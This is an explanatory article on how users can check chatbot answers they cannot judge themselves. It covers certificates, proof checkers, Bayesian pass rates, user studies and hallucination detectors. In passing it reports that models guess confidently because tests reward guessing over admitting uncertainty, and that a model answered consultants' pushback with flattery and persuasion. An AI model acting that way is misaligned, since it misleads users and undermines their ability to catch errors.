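# Checking AI answers you cannot judge yourself with proofs, tests and automated fact-checks

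## What it means to check an answer you do not know

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and use them to write replies. People ask chatbots questions because they do not know the answers. The replies are fluent, often include figures and reasons, and read much the same whether they are right or wrong, so a person who does not already know the answer usually cannot tell which by reading.

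For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and marked the replies by hand. Most of the answers were accurate. One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings. The fact-checkers found that Gemini had taken a running total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus that day. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave right answers and outdated ones in the same confident tone.

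Gemini's figure is a confident error, a false statement that a model presents with no sign of doubt. To catch one, a user needs a checker, which here means any procedure that takes a claim and supporting material and returns a verdict on the claim. A program that verifies proofs is a checker, and so is a person with a calculator. A checker can mistakenly reject a true claim, which wastes time, or accept a false one, which is called a false pass. A false pass usually does more damage because it makes the user more confident in the error.

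The number of errors to catch depends heavily on the model and the questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%.

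For someone who already has an answer, the more important ratio is the share of the answers a model gives that are wrong. Calculated from the same figures, this share is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score (54) and a hallucination rate of 11%.

Neither number applies directly to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and the benchmark counts wrong answers without recording how sure they sounded. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score zero. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

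Researchers at OpenAI argue that models answer when they could decline because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and a blank earns nothing, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Outside such tests, the Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared chatbots' replies about public services with official sources and found that the models rarely admitted they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

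Reading an answer more carefully is a poor way to catch errors, because people miss convincing ones. Looking everything up can use up the hours that the tool saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out. The time a check takes therefore matters, and for some questions it is very short.

### Checking without knowing

Most people don't know whether 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is prime, and finding out by hand would take a very long time. But suppose a chatbot replies that it is not prime because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. You can check this with one multiplication. You don't need to know how to find factors, and it makes no difference whether these came from a mathematician or a lucky guess.

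The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that lets a checker confirm an answer without having to find it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) builds a general account of software on this idea. An ordinary program takes an input and returns only an output, so the user cannot tell whether the output is right. A certifying program also returns a certificate. A separate, much simpler checker then takes the input, output and certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves that the output is correct for that input.

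Their introductory example is a question about networks, which can be restated as a classroom problem. A teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that no two pupils who quarrel end up together. If the program answers "possible", the certificate is the two lists of names, and the teacher checks each list for pairs who quarrel. If the program answers "impossible", the certificate can be a ring of five pupils in which Ann quarrels with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, Dee with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann goes in the first group, Ben must go in the second, Cal in the first, Dee in the second and Eve in the first. That puts Eve with Ann, and they quarrel, so no split can work.

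There is a theorem that every impossible case contains a ring like this, with an odd number of members. The teacher does not need the theorem and only has to see that this particular ring rules out a split. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker is of little use unless the user can also understand why the certificate proves the answer.

Checking a "yes" and checking a "no" also take different amounts of work for logic formulas, and the gap is much larger. A formula here is a list of clauses that must all be true, built from variables that can each be true or false. One example has three clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", and "not x or y". A claim that some assignment satisfies all three is easy to confirm once someone supplies the assignment. Substituting true for both x and y shows that every clause holds.

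If we add a fourth clause, "not x or not y", no assignment satisfies all four, so there is no solution to substitute and check. With two variables, a sceptic can try all four combinations. But each further variable doubles the number of combinations, and a hundred variables give about 10^30, so a claim that no assignment works needs a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a two-step proof for these four clauses. If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, which makes the second clause false. So x must be true, but then the third clause forces y to be true, which makes the fourth clause false.

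Solvers, the programs that search for satisfying assignments, can write such a proof as they run. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes the certificate as a log of the solver's deductions, which a separate program reads to confirm that each one follows from those before it. In the format that Philipp uses, each line also lists the earlier clauses it depends on, so the checker does no searching. These logs can be too long for a person to read, but the steps are simple enough for a small program to verify one by one. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports checking a 200-terabyte log for a problem about colouring whole numbers.

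The difference matters in practice because people often want the "no". Philipp's examples come from computer security, where the valuable answers are that no attack path exists or that no configuration is cheaper. A bare "no" from a solver or a chatbot gives the user nothing to inspect.

Some quick checks are only partial. McConnell and colleagues trace the whole idea back to al-Khwarizmi, who described a partial check on multiplication. In one such check, casting out nines, you replace each number with the sum of its digits, repeat until one digit remains, and see whether the multiplication still works. For 83 × 97 = 8,051, the left side becomes 2 × 7 = 14, which reduces to 5, and 8,051 also reduces to 5. But so does the wrong answer 8,501. Swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so the check always misses that error.

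A better partial check has a known chance of catching any error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a conflict where one exists, however the model answers. Its example is Freivalds' test, which checks whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, without multiplying A by B again. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. If the checker runs ten independent rounds, a wrong C passes all ten with a probability below one in a thousand.

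For many questions, checking an answer is not much easier than finding it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that judge solutions, separates problems like Sudoku, where a filled grid is far easier to check than to find, from factual recall, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. (It groups matrix products with the problems that have no shortcut. That may well be right for a model that simply redoes the multiplication, but Freivalds' test can check a product with less work.) A second model asked whether a treaty dates from 1847 or 1848 can't reliably judge the answer unless it knows the date. A better check needs an outside source, such as the treaty.

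### What the checker itself rests on

Even a perfect certificate needs a working checker. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) recalls that one of its authors used to argue that checkers could be assumed correct because they are simple programs. The paper instead proved checkers correct. This seems to have been wise, since Philipp found defects in three proof checkers that could make them pass invalid proofs, including drat-trim, a standard tool for checking solvers' logs.

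The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. For the multiplication above, that is the calculator and the copying of the digits. For Philipp's own checkers, it includes the program that verifies their proofs, the compilers, the code that reads the input files and prints the result, and a human judgement that the specification (the precise statement of what a program must do) matches what people meant.

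The printing code needs its own entry because a fault there can get past a checker's formal verification. During testing, a version of one checker with its two exits deliberately swapped still passed its own formal verification and printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the verification to cover that step. The Latin squares search had a different type of entry. Each time the solver found a solution, the search added a clause to stop it from turning up again. The log records those clauses as trusted additions, which the proof alone does not justify.

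A small trusted base does not make a verdict right. It does tell a user where to look when deciding whether to believe it.

### Four kinds of claim

Certificates work well for mathematics and some computation, but most questions people ask chatbots are about other things. Whether a claim can have a checker, and what kind, depends on what would make the claim true.

Some claims, such as theorems or "No assignment satisfies these four clauses", can be proved from definitions, without evidence about the outside world. A valid proof settles such a claim permanently, and software called a proof assistant can check the proof line by line.

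Other claims are about what a program does when it runs. For example, a chatbot might write a script and say that it removes every duplicate row from a customer list. The user can run the script and look at the list. This shows whether the script worked on that list, but it is weaker evidence about the next one. As McConnell and colleagues note about testing in general, trying a program on some inputs does not show that it has no bugs on the rest.

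The small-boats figure is the kind of claim that has to be checked against a source. Reasoning cannot establish how many people landed on a given beach, but officials counted them and published the count. A checker has to find that record and compare the claim with it. At best, this shows that the claim agrees with the record, which may be out of date or wrong.

No checker yet exists for forecasts and judgements. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the example "this drug target is promising" and describes as unsolved the problem of translating such empirical claims into a form that a proof checker could handle. The outcome will eventually show whether a forecast was right, but a company that must decide this month whether to fund the drug cannot wait for it.

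Real answers mix all of these. A reply that recommends the drug target may cite a trial, calculate an effect size from its data and conclude that the prospects are good. A user can look up the trial and rerun the calculation. If both hold up, the recommendation rests on sound inputs, but the conclusion that the prospects are good is still a judgement, which neither check verifies.

### From the question to the user's conclusion

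The checker's verdict is only one step in checking an answer, and an error can enter at any step. The user asks a question, and the answer contains a claim. A person or program puts the claim into a form that the checker accepts. The checker returns a verdict, and the user draws a conclusion about the original question.

A claim can be true without answering the user's question. Full Fact found chatbots that stated rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a user in Scotland asks about a rule and gets the English one, the sentence sent for checking may pass because it is true, but the user is still misinformed.

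The step from the claim to a checkable form is more treacherous, because the result looks rigorous. Someone checking Gemini's figure with a calculator would have turned the claim into 14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210, which is correct. The error was that this subtraction didn't match "the first half of 2026", and no calculator can test that. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) describes the same hazard in mathematics. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement is short, so a machine can check the proof while a person checks only that the formal statement means the same as the theorem. Miranda thinks this is a very good trade, and it clearly saves people work, but Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

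The next step is the verdict, which the defects in checkers described above can make wrong. A sound checker can also be given the wrong material. Philipp found a solver that produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which catalogues failures of this type in systems built on language models, describes a verifier that got all 42 of its test cases right but failed in use. In some runs, the model being checked had split the problem into the wrong parts and passed those to the verifier. In others, the verifier never received the final answer. The paper attributes every failure in its catalogue to what the verdict was based on, and none to the verifier's own judgement. This result is notable, though it comes from a single catalogue.

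The last step is the user's own inference from the verdict. Many of the security results that Philipp lists hold only up to a bound, such as no leak within a certain number of execution steps. A user who remembers only "no leak" has concluded more than the checker established.

### What a pass is worth

No checker outside mathematics is perfect, so a user who sees "correct" needs some idea of how far to believe it. Three quantities decide this. Let t be the share of claims that are true before any checking, p the share of true claims that pass, and f the share of false claims that pass. Then, by Bayes' rule:

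chance that a passed claim is true = (t × p) ÷ (t × p + (1 − t) × f)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and a checker passes 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. It passes 855 true claims and 30 false ones, so the error rate falls from 10% among all the claims to 3.4% among those that pass. If the checker instead passed 90% of the false claims, 90 of the 945 claims that passed would be false. That is an error rate of 9.5%, only slightly lower than with no check at all.

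The next table gives the error rate among passed claims for other starting points, with p held at 95%. The middle row is close to Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, counting only the questions it attempted.

| Errors before checking | 90% of false claims pass | 30% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 24% | 23.0% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |

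Passing a check multiplies an answer's odds of being wrong by f/p, the rate at which the checker passes false claims divided by the rate at which it passes true ones. A checker that passes both equally often leaves those odds unchanged. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives an example. It had one language model question another and then accept or reject its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, which the paper attributes to the verifying model lacking the knowledge to judge them.

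Rejections need the same care, because a rejected claim may be true. In the first example, the checker rejected 115 claims, of which 45, or 39%, were true. The weaker checker rejected 55, of which 45 were true. For certificates, Philipp states that a "not certified" verdict establishes nothing about the answer, because the answer may be wrong or the supporting material may be faulty.

Of the three quantities, f is usually the hardest to learn, and it has to cover every step from the original claim to the checker's result. A proof checker may pass practically no invalid proofs. But if one false claim in ten is turned into a true and provable statement before it reaches the checker, f is at least 10%, and improving the checker won't lower it. If 90% of claims are true at the start, this alone leaves an error rate of about 1.2% among the passes, roughly ten times what you would expect from the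 checker's own record.

Repeating a check lowers f only if the repetitions can fail independently. Freivalds' test draws fresh random numbers each round, so a miss in one round does not make a miss in the next more likely. Asking the same chatbot again whether it is sure does not guarantee this independence, because whatever caused the original error is still there.

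## Which claims people check and which errors they miss

Nobody can check every claim in an AI's answers, so users have to choose which ones to give a checker. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. Users who don't know the answer have to choose without knowing where the errors are, and any false claim they don't pick stays in the answer, however good the checker is.

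### Why errors do not stand out

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks and describes two ways doubt can start. Something in the reply may look wrong because it is implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what the reader knows. Or the reader may know that certain types of claim, such as citations or medical advice, are often wrong.

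Spotting an implausible claim usually takes knowledge that the user lacks. Someone who doesn't know how many people cross the Channel in small boats would find Gemini's figure of 12,210 as plausible as any other five-digit number. Contradictions are easier to spot because the reader only has to compare two parts of the reply, but many wrong answers contain no contradictions.

The wording of a reply does little to help users spot errors, since wrong replies can be as fluent as right ones. Blanchard and colleagues add that users are usually focused on another task, such as choosing a car or understanding a symptom. Research on conversation finds that people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

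None of the 18 studies tested whether people check riskier types of claim more carefully. Those on a risky subject, such as medicine, typically covered only that subject, so they had no safer one to compare it with.

People also guess at what a model knows from what they have seen it do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on this habit. If a friend is fussy about grammar, you might expect them to be good at constructing sentences too. The researchers argue that people reason about language models the same way. This is riskier with a model, which may explain a tax rule well and still get the sum wrong.

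### What people check when a search is one click away

Yazan and colleagues tested what people do when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and made three of the answers wrong. A button opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which kills people by spreading disease, not by eating them.

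Most participants either checked every time or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

When users have no sense of which claims are wrong, choosing which ones to check is roughly as good as picking at random. If two of a reply's 20 claims are false, a user who checks five has a 55% chance of missing both errors, even with a perfect checker.

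People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside website, though they rated their trust after the task, so catching the chatbot in an error may have lowered the rating. Participants were more likely to open a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but they weren't very good at judging which questions were hard. The question they got wrong most often was about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and on average they rated it the second easiest of the six for a chatbot.

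People seem especially likely to accept wrong claims that fit what they already believe. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic did worse, with about 35% lower odds of a right answer per standard deviation of familiarity in the fitted model. Most of them felt they knew very little, with average ratings around 2 out of 7, but even a little familiarity may make a wrong answer feel right. Many people have heard, for example, that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal. Familiarity did not clearly reduce checking, so it may have affected how people weighed what they found.

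Direct evidence that people skip checks on claims they agree with is weaker than the citations suggest. Yazan and colleagues support this claim by citing *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), which studied how people word their searches when checking news. That paper mentions the preference for agreeable search results only as a finding of earlier research.

Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers either, probably partly because Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answers in search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the paper suggests these tools as another way to verify answers. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so people who use several AI tools may simply be better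 at this sort of question.

Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, far more than most users see, and the participants had agreed to install tracking software. In ordinary use, people may well be less wary because they see fewer errors, and so check less.

### When searching makes things worse

Yazan and colleagues also cite Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, as evidence that people anchor on the first source they meet. The experiments actually show that searching online to check a false story can make people believe it.

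Aslett and colleagues asked Americans to judge recent news articles, and used the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers as the standard. In the first experiment, they encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging. Those participants were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a misleading article as true. In the second, the same people judged an article before and after searching. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. Three further experiments, including one that used articles several months old, had results in the same direction.

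The fifth experiment recorded people's search results. The increase in belief appeared among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. When people searched for the headline or web address of a misleading article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable publishers are unlikely to use, so a search that includes it tends to return sites that repeat the story.

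Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed the data from this experiment and found the same pattern. People who ended up believing a misleading article had used more of its headline in their searches. They had also searched slightly fewer times, 1.53 on average against 1.82. A user who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem, though neither study tested this.

Searching online sometimes helps people recognize misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before. The average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on what appears to be a five-point scale. These people doubted the videos from the start and may have searched for reasons to reject them.

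### Claims that sound like evidence

A false claim is harder to spot once the user has adopted it as one of their own reasons. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies, with 295 and 242 participants, whose plans the researchers registered in advance. Participants read standard information about a choice of medication, then received an AI reply containing milder or more serious false claims. In the first study, the more serious claims changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed a drug's speed against how long its effects last. They also made people more likely to confuse the AI's claims with the standard information, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

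In the second study, participants talked through their decisions. Those who had received the more serious falsehoods used them more in their reasoning. They also evaluated less critically and relied less on the original information, even though they had read it before the AI replied. The effects were more limited when people later passed the information on or looked back on the task. Still, someone who can't remember that a reason came from a chatbot has no particular cause to check it.

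Explanations can also lead people to rely on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants also asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

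Tone may also matter. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants the same answers in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start and emojis throughout. When the answer was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it but had no clear effect on whether they checked it. The increase in agreement was one of many results in the study, and the statistical evidence for it was not especially strong. Pak and colleagues, in another experiment in the review, report that a polite AI makes users less susceptible to false answers, so the effect of tone is still uncertain.

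### What readers think a model knows

A model can produce a numerical confidence score for an answer, but users do not normally see it. If the score tracks how often the model is right, users could use it to decide which answers to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares these scores with readers' confidence in the same answers. In a UC Irvine news report (2025), Mark Steyvers, who led the research, describes a calibration gap between what models know and what people think they know. People generally overestimate how accurate the answers are. He also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

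To decide which answers to check, a reader needs discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) more than calibration (having confidence that matches the model's accuracy). Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. A reader who thinks each answer is 90% likely to be right is too trusting. A reader who puts each answer at 70% is calibrated overall but still doesn't know which three to check.

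The study found that wording an explanation with more or less certainty changed readers' confidence in the answer. The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's score. Under their rule, the explanation is hesitant if the score is below one threshold, confident if it is above a second, higher threshold, and moderately certain if it is in between.

They simulated this by discarding any of their existing responses where the wording did not match the score. For the remaining responses, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study used a system that worked this way, and the study measured readers' confidence rather than whether they decided to check. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which uncertainty did not lead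 people to look for more information when an AI was present.

### Warnings and other prompts

A warning label is the easiest remedy for a company to add, but the evidence that it works is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, who showed medical students the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" while they worked on diagnoses. The notice did not change how much the students followed the chatbot's advice. In another experiment, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general, but the false claims they read influenced them just as much.

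Bo and colleagues tested three ways of presenting AI advice to 400 people who were solving logic problems and estimating numbers from images. The first kept a disclaimer on the screen, the second highlighted the words the model was least sure of, and the third implied the answer without stating it. Each made people accept wrong advice less often in at least some settings. But people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after making a poor choice.

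If a warning makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong, errors can still be just as common among the answers they accept.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contained a visible inconsistency. The reviewers interpret this to mean that sources make checking easier. This depends on whether people open the sources and what they find there, which a later section covers.

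Most of this evidence is indirect. All 18 studies in the review look at whether people relied on an answer, but only six look at whether they verified it and two at whether they were sceptical. If fewer people follow a wrong answer, more people may have checked it, or people may just have become warier of all answers.

### Experts and novices

Expertise probably helps people spot errors in their own field, because they know enough for a mistake to look odd. Knowing where an AI system is likely to fail is a different skill, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants that suggests even specialists struggle with it.

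Axios reports a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more its replies used flattery and other persuasive techniques. People who write about AI for a living can also miss errors. Axios mentions a reporter who lost his job after his story about AI included quotes that an AI had made up.

Knowledge about chatbots may help in a different way from knowledge of the subject. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "transformer". When the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly. They did not check more often than others, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

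Novices can have trouble getting the right answer even from a model that can produce it alone. In a trial also included in the review, Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical cases to 1,298 members of the public, who used either a language model or, in the control group, their ordinary resources. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the same models working alone did so in 94.9%. The control group did at least as well as the people with a model. The trial used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at eliciting details that patients leave out. But the trial is a good reason not to rely on a model's test scores alone when deciding how much to check.

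None of these experiments gave specialists and lay people the same wrong answers, so they can't show how large the expert's advantage is.

### Whether people can learn to find more errors

Some habits seem to go with catching more errors. In another study from the review, Liu and colleagues inserted plausible false information into a model's replies while 77 people worked on quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The people who were misled least read the task carefully and looked closely at details. Those who were misled most tended to copy whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. This does not show that teaching people the better habits would help them catch more errors.

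Spending more time on a claim does not reliably help people judge it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early experiment on judging claims with a model's help, found almost no correlation between time and accuracy (0.10). Among people who saw the model's explanations, the slower ones tended to be less accurate.

Elsweiler and colleagues tested whether tips help people judge a misleading news article with a search engine. They showed one of four tips to most of their 200 participants. The table gives the share who correctly called the article misleading and the average time spent on the whole study.

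| Tip shown | Judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 6.2 minutes |
| Read the first paragraph fully before searching | 57.1% | 6.2 minutes |
| Search in your own words | 55.1% | 6.7 minutes |
| Make several searches | 51.3% | 8.7 minutes |
| Read all the search results before writing a query | 77.8% | 7.8 minutes |

Reading all the results, the best of the four tips, takes only a minute and a half, but with about 40 people in each group it could easily have come out this far ahead by luck. The planned test measured the quality of the search results, and the tips made no significant difference to that. Every article in the study was misleading, so a tip that made people suspicious of everything would have scored just as well as one that helped them tell true from false.

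The review's best evidence of real improvement comes from Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where a particular AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. The review gives no figure for the extra time this took. Most of the work probably comes earlier, since someone has to test the system to find its weak points and may have to repeat this when the model changes.

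Even people who know how to check may not do it at work. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers fail to check AI-generated content mainly because no one is paying attention to the errors.

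## Choosing claims to check by risk, sampling and software

Users who can't tell which claims look wrong can start by checking the ones that would do the most harm if wrong, pick some at random, or use software to flag the ones most likely to be false.

### Checking what would cost the most

A check is worth doing when

chance of error × loss if wrong × chance the check catches it > cost of checking

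Suppose a chatbot tells a business owner that a machine qualifies for a tax credit, and she will lose $10,000 if she buys the machine and the claim is false. An accountant charges $50 to check the claim and would catch an error 70% of the time. If the claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, the check saves 0.03 × $10,000 × 0.70 = $210 on average, about four times its price. If she stood to lose only $500, the same check would save $10.50 on average and would not be worth buying.

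The owner knows the price of the check, can estimate the loss, and may have some idea how good the accountant is. But she doesn't know how likely the claim is to be wrong, because a benchmark's error rate may not apply to her question.

She can still use the rule by working out the chance of error at which the check breaks even, which is $50 ÷ ($10,000 × 0.70), or about 0.7%. Few people have grounds to believe that fewer than 1 in 140 of a chatbot's tax answers are wrong, so she should pay the accountant. With $500 at stake, the threshold is about 14%, and she needs a better estimate of the chance of error.

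The loss should include everything that depends on the claim. If a sales forecast uses a population figure from a chatbot, an error in the figure spoils the forecast too. The rule also leaves out the cost of rejecting true claims. If the accountant wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and giving up a valid credit costs $1,000, this adds about $48 to the average cost of the check, but the check is still worth doing.

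### Picking claims at random

Ranking claims by stakes doesn't help much with a long report in which no single claim stands out. Checking a few claims at random is an alternative, but it finds fewer errors than people might expect.

Take a report with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader who checks five at random with a perfect checker. The chance that all five are true is

(38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36) = 76.3%

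so the reader has a 23.7% chance of finding at least one error. For n checks, the chance of missing both is (40 − n) × (39 − n) ÷ (40 × 39), which first falls below 5% at 31 checks.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 44.2% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| 31 | 95.4% | 59.6% |
| 39 | 100% | 95.0% |

A reader who wants to remove every error therefore has to check nearly everything. Random checks are more useful for judging how bad a report is overall. If half of the 40 claims were false, five random checks would find no errors only 2.4% of the time. Finding none in five checks is therefore good evidence that the report is not that bad, but little evidence of whether it contains two errors.

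Random checks can also estimate the error rate that the business owner didn't know. If someone checks 100 random claims from the same chatbot on the same kind of question and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below her threshold of 0.7%, they would need to check about 420 claims and find no errors. Hardly anyone has a record that long, so for expensive decisions it is usually safer to check the claim.

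The checker has to pick claims at random, for example by numbering them and using a random number generator. People who start at the top may check only the most accurate part of the reply. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long replies from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the fitted share of unsupported claims on one set of questions rose from about 11% at the start of a reply to about 28% at the end.

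Errors also came in runs. In a smaller model from the same family, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim (1.71 times the rate). This is one researcher's preprint, and the models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. But it suggests that a reader who finds a false claim should check the next one before going back to random picks.

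### Letting software flag claims

Some software only separates claims worth checking, such as statements of fact, from opinions and small talk. This is unlikely to shorten the list of claims to check much, since most replies to people looking for information contain something worth checking. It also doesn't identify which claims are false.

Error detectors give each claim a risk score. Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

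If the scores of true and false claims in the 40-claim report follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that flags 10% of the true claims would flag about 70% of the false ones. The reader would have about five flagged claims to check and, if the detector's misses are independent, a 91% chance of finding at least one of the two errors. With an AUROC of 0.70, the detector would flag about 30% of the false claims, and the chance would be about 50%, which is still much higher than with five random checks.

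Detectors use several kinds of signal, the simplest of which is the probability a model gave each token it wrote. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. If it writes that a treaty dates from 1847, it may have given the final "7" a probability of 52% and "8" 41%. A detector can average the probabilities of the chosen tokens over the answer or take the lowest. A low probability may indicate an error, but it can also mean that there were several good ways to word the same fact.

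The detector can also prompt the model for a confidence percentage. Another method, called P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and reads off the probability of the token "True".

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so an answer with little behind it tends to change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that ignores differences in wording. Their method collects ten answers and groups those that mean the same, which it tests by asking whether each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

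entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split eight to two, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

A model answered Portugal each time the researchers asked which country has fado as its national music, but it gave a different function each time they asked what the protein STARD10 does. The method can raise false alarms. Some answers about the launch of a British television service gave the year and others the full date, and the method counted these as different meanings.

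Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True). Users can try a rough version of semantic entropy without extra software by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared all these signals on two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o, which are now well behind the leading models. The table gives the range of AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on single claims from long answers about rivers and mushrooms. Semantic entropy works on whole short answers, so for the long answers the table shows a related method that counts how many sampled answers support a claim.

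| Signal | Short factual answers | Single claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.54–0.80 | not tested |
| Stated confidence | 0.57–0.69 | 0.54–0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.64–0.78 | 0.56–0.70 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.77–0.84 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Best combination of signals | 0.78–0.87 | 0.67–0.74 |

Agreement among samples was the best single signal here, but P(True) was better for some mathematics problems. Token probabilities worked well for GPT-4o and were nearly useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the signals were weaker on long answers, where readers most need help choosing which claims to check.

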